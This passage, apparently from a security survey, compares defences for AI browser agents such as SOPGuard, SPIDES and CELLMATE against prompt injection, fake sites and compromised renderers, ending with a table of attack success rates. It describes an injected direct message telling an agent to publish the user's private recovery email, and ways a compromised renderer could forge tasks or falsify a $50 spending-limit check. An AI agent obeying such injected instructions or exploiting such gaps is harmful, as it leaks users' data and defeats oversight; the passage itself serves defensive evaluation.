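Attacks within one site are a serious problem for any design based on origins. In one of the SPIDES tests, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. Because the data stayed on the same site, SOPGuard never prompted for approval, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile but stopped it from clicking "Save changes".

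SPIDES has a similar weakness. Its labels list the sites that may read a piece of data, but not all the people on each site. For example, the labels can allow a user's mail service to read their messages, but they can't fully distinguish a colleague from a stranger who uses the same service.

Many legitimate tasks also need several sites, including 22 of the 56 tasks in the SPIDES test. In one, the agent had to copy a product's name from a deals site into a shopping search engine to check a discount. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the name was public, while SPIDES asked in four. A design that asks for approval whenever data moves between sites is therefore too strict about public information and too lenient about data that stays within one site.

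### Does the protection survive a broken renderer?

Zverev and colleagues, Nikolić and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues all exclude attacks on the browser itself, and Iqbal assumes that the browser is uncompromised. We therefore have to look at where each design's code runs to infer how it would cope with a compromised renderer process.

INTACT is the most exposed because its recording code runs alongside the page's own scripts, which might tamper with it without an exploit. Iqbal proposes moving that code into the browser, where the page's scripts couldn't reach it.

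CELLMATE's fixed rules would probably hold even if an attacker compromised the renderer, because the renderer still has to send its requests through the rest of the browser. Its conditional rules are weaker. To enforce a $50 limit, for example, the extension reads the total from the shop's page with a content script, which runs in the renderer, so an attacker who controls that renderer could report a total of $10 for an order that exceeds the limit.

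SPIDES ignores labels on untrusted sites, so an attacker who compromises the renderer there gains nothing by changing them. On a trusted site, an attacker who compromises the renderer could label injected text as the site's own.

These designs also depend on the agent taking orders only from the user. If a compromised renderer can forge a task, as in most of the products that Lee, Keum and colleagues examined, any rules derived from that task will allow what the attacker wants. CELLMATE's confirmation step might alert the user to a forged task, but only if they read it.

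### The designs compared

In the table, "measured" means a published test gives a result, "argued" means the answer follows from how the design works, and "unknown" means there is neither a test nor a convincing argument.

| Design | Browser exploit | Prompt injection | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Argued: no sessions to steal, but the machine is still exposed | Argued: no accounts to misuse | Argued: fewer details to give away, but false information still works |
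| Separate profile | Argued: protects other accounts unless the exploit escapes the sandbox | Argued: limits the damage to the profile's accounts | Argued: limits what a fake shop can obtain |
| Credential broker | Argued: other sites' passwords stay safe inside the sandbox, but open sessions may not | Argued: hides the password, not the session | Argued: won't fill in a password at the wrong address |
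| Confirmation prompts | Argued: no help, since an exploit needn't ask | Unknown: depends on the user's attention | Unknown: depends on the user noticing the fake |
| Chrome's critic and site limits | Unknown | Argued: blocks actions that don't fit the task | Argued: little help if the fake fits the task |
| SOPGuard | Unknown | Measured: no leaks on SOPBench, but 53–73% of a wider set of attacks succeeded | Measured for false data: 30–50% of attacks succeeded |
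| CELLMATE | Argued: fixed rules hold, conditional ones may not | Measured: blocked 12 of 12 forbidden actions | Argued: blocks fake sites that the user hasn't approved |
| Content masking | Unknown | Measured: no injected instructions succeeded | Measured for false data: 43–63% of attacks succeeded |
| INTACT | Argued: weak, since even page scripts might tamper with it | Measured: 12.8% of attacks reached the user as a request | Measured for bait: 24% of attacks reached the user as a request |
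| SPIDES | Argued: holds on untrusted sites, weaker on trusted ones | Measured: none succeeded, with a perfect approver | Measured for false data: none of six attacks succeeded, with a perfect approver |
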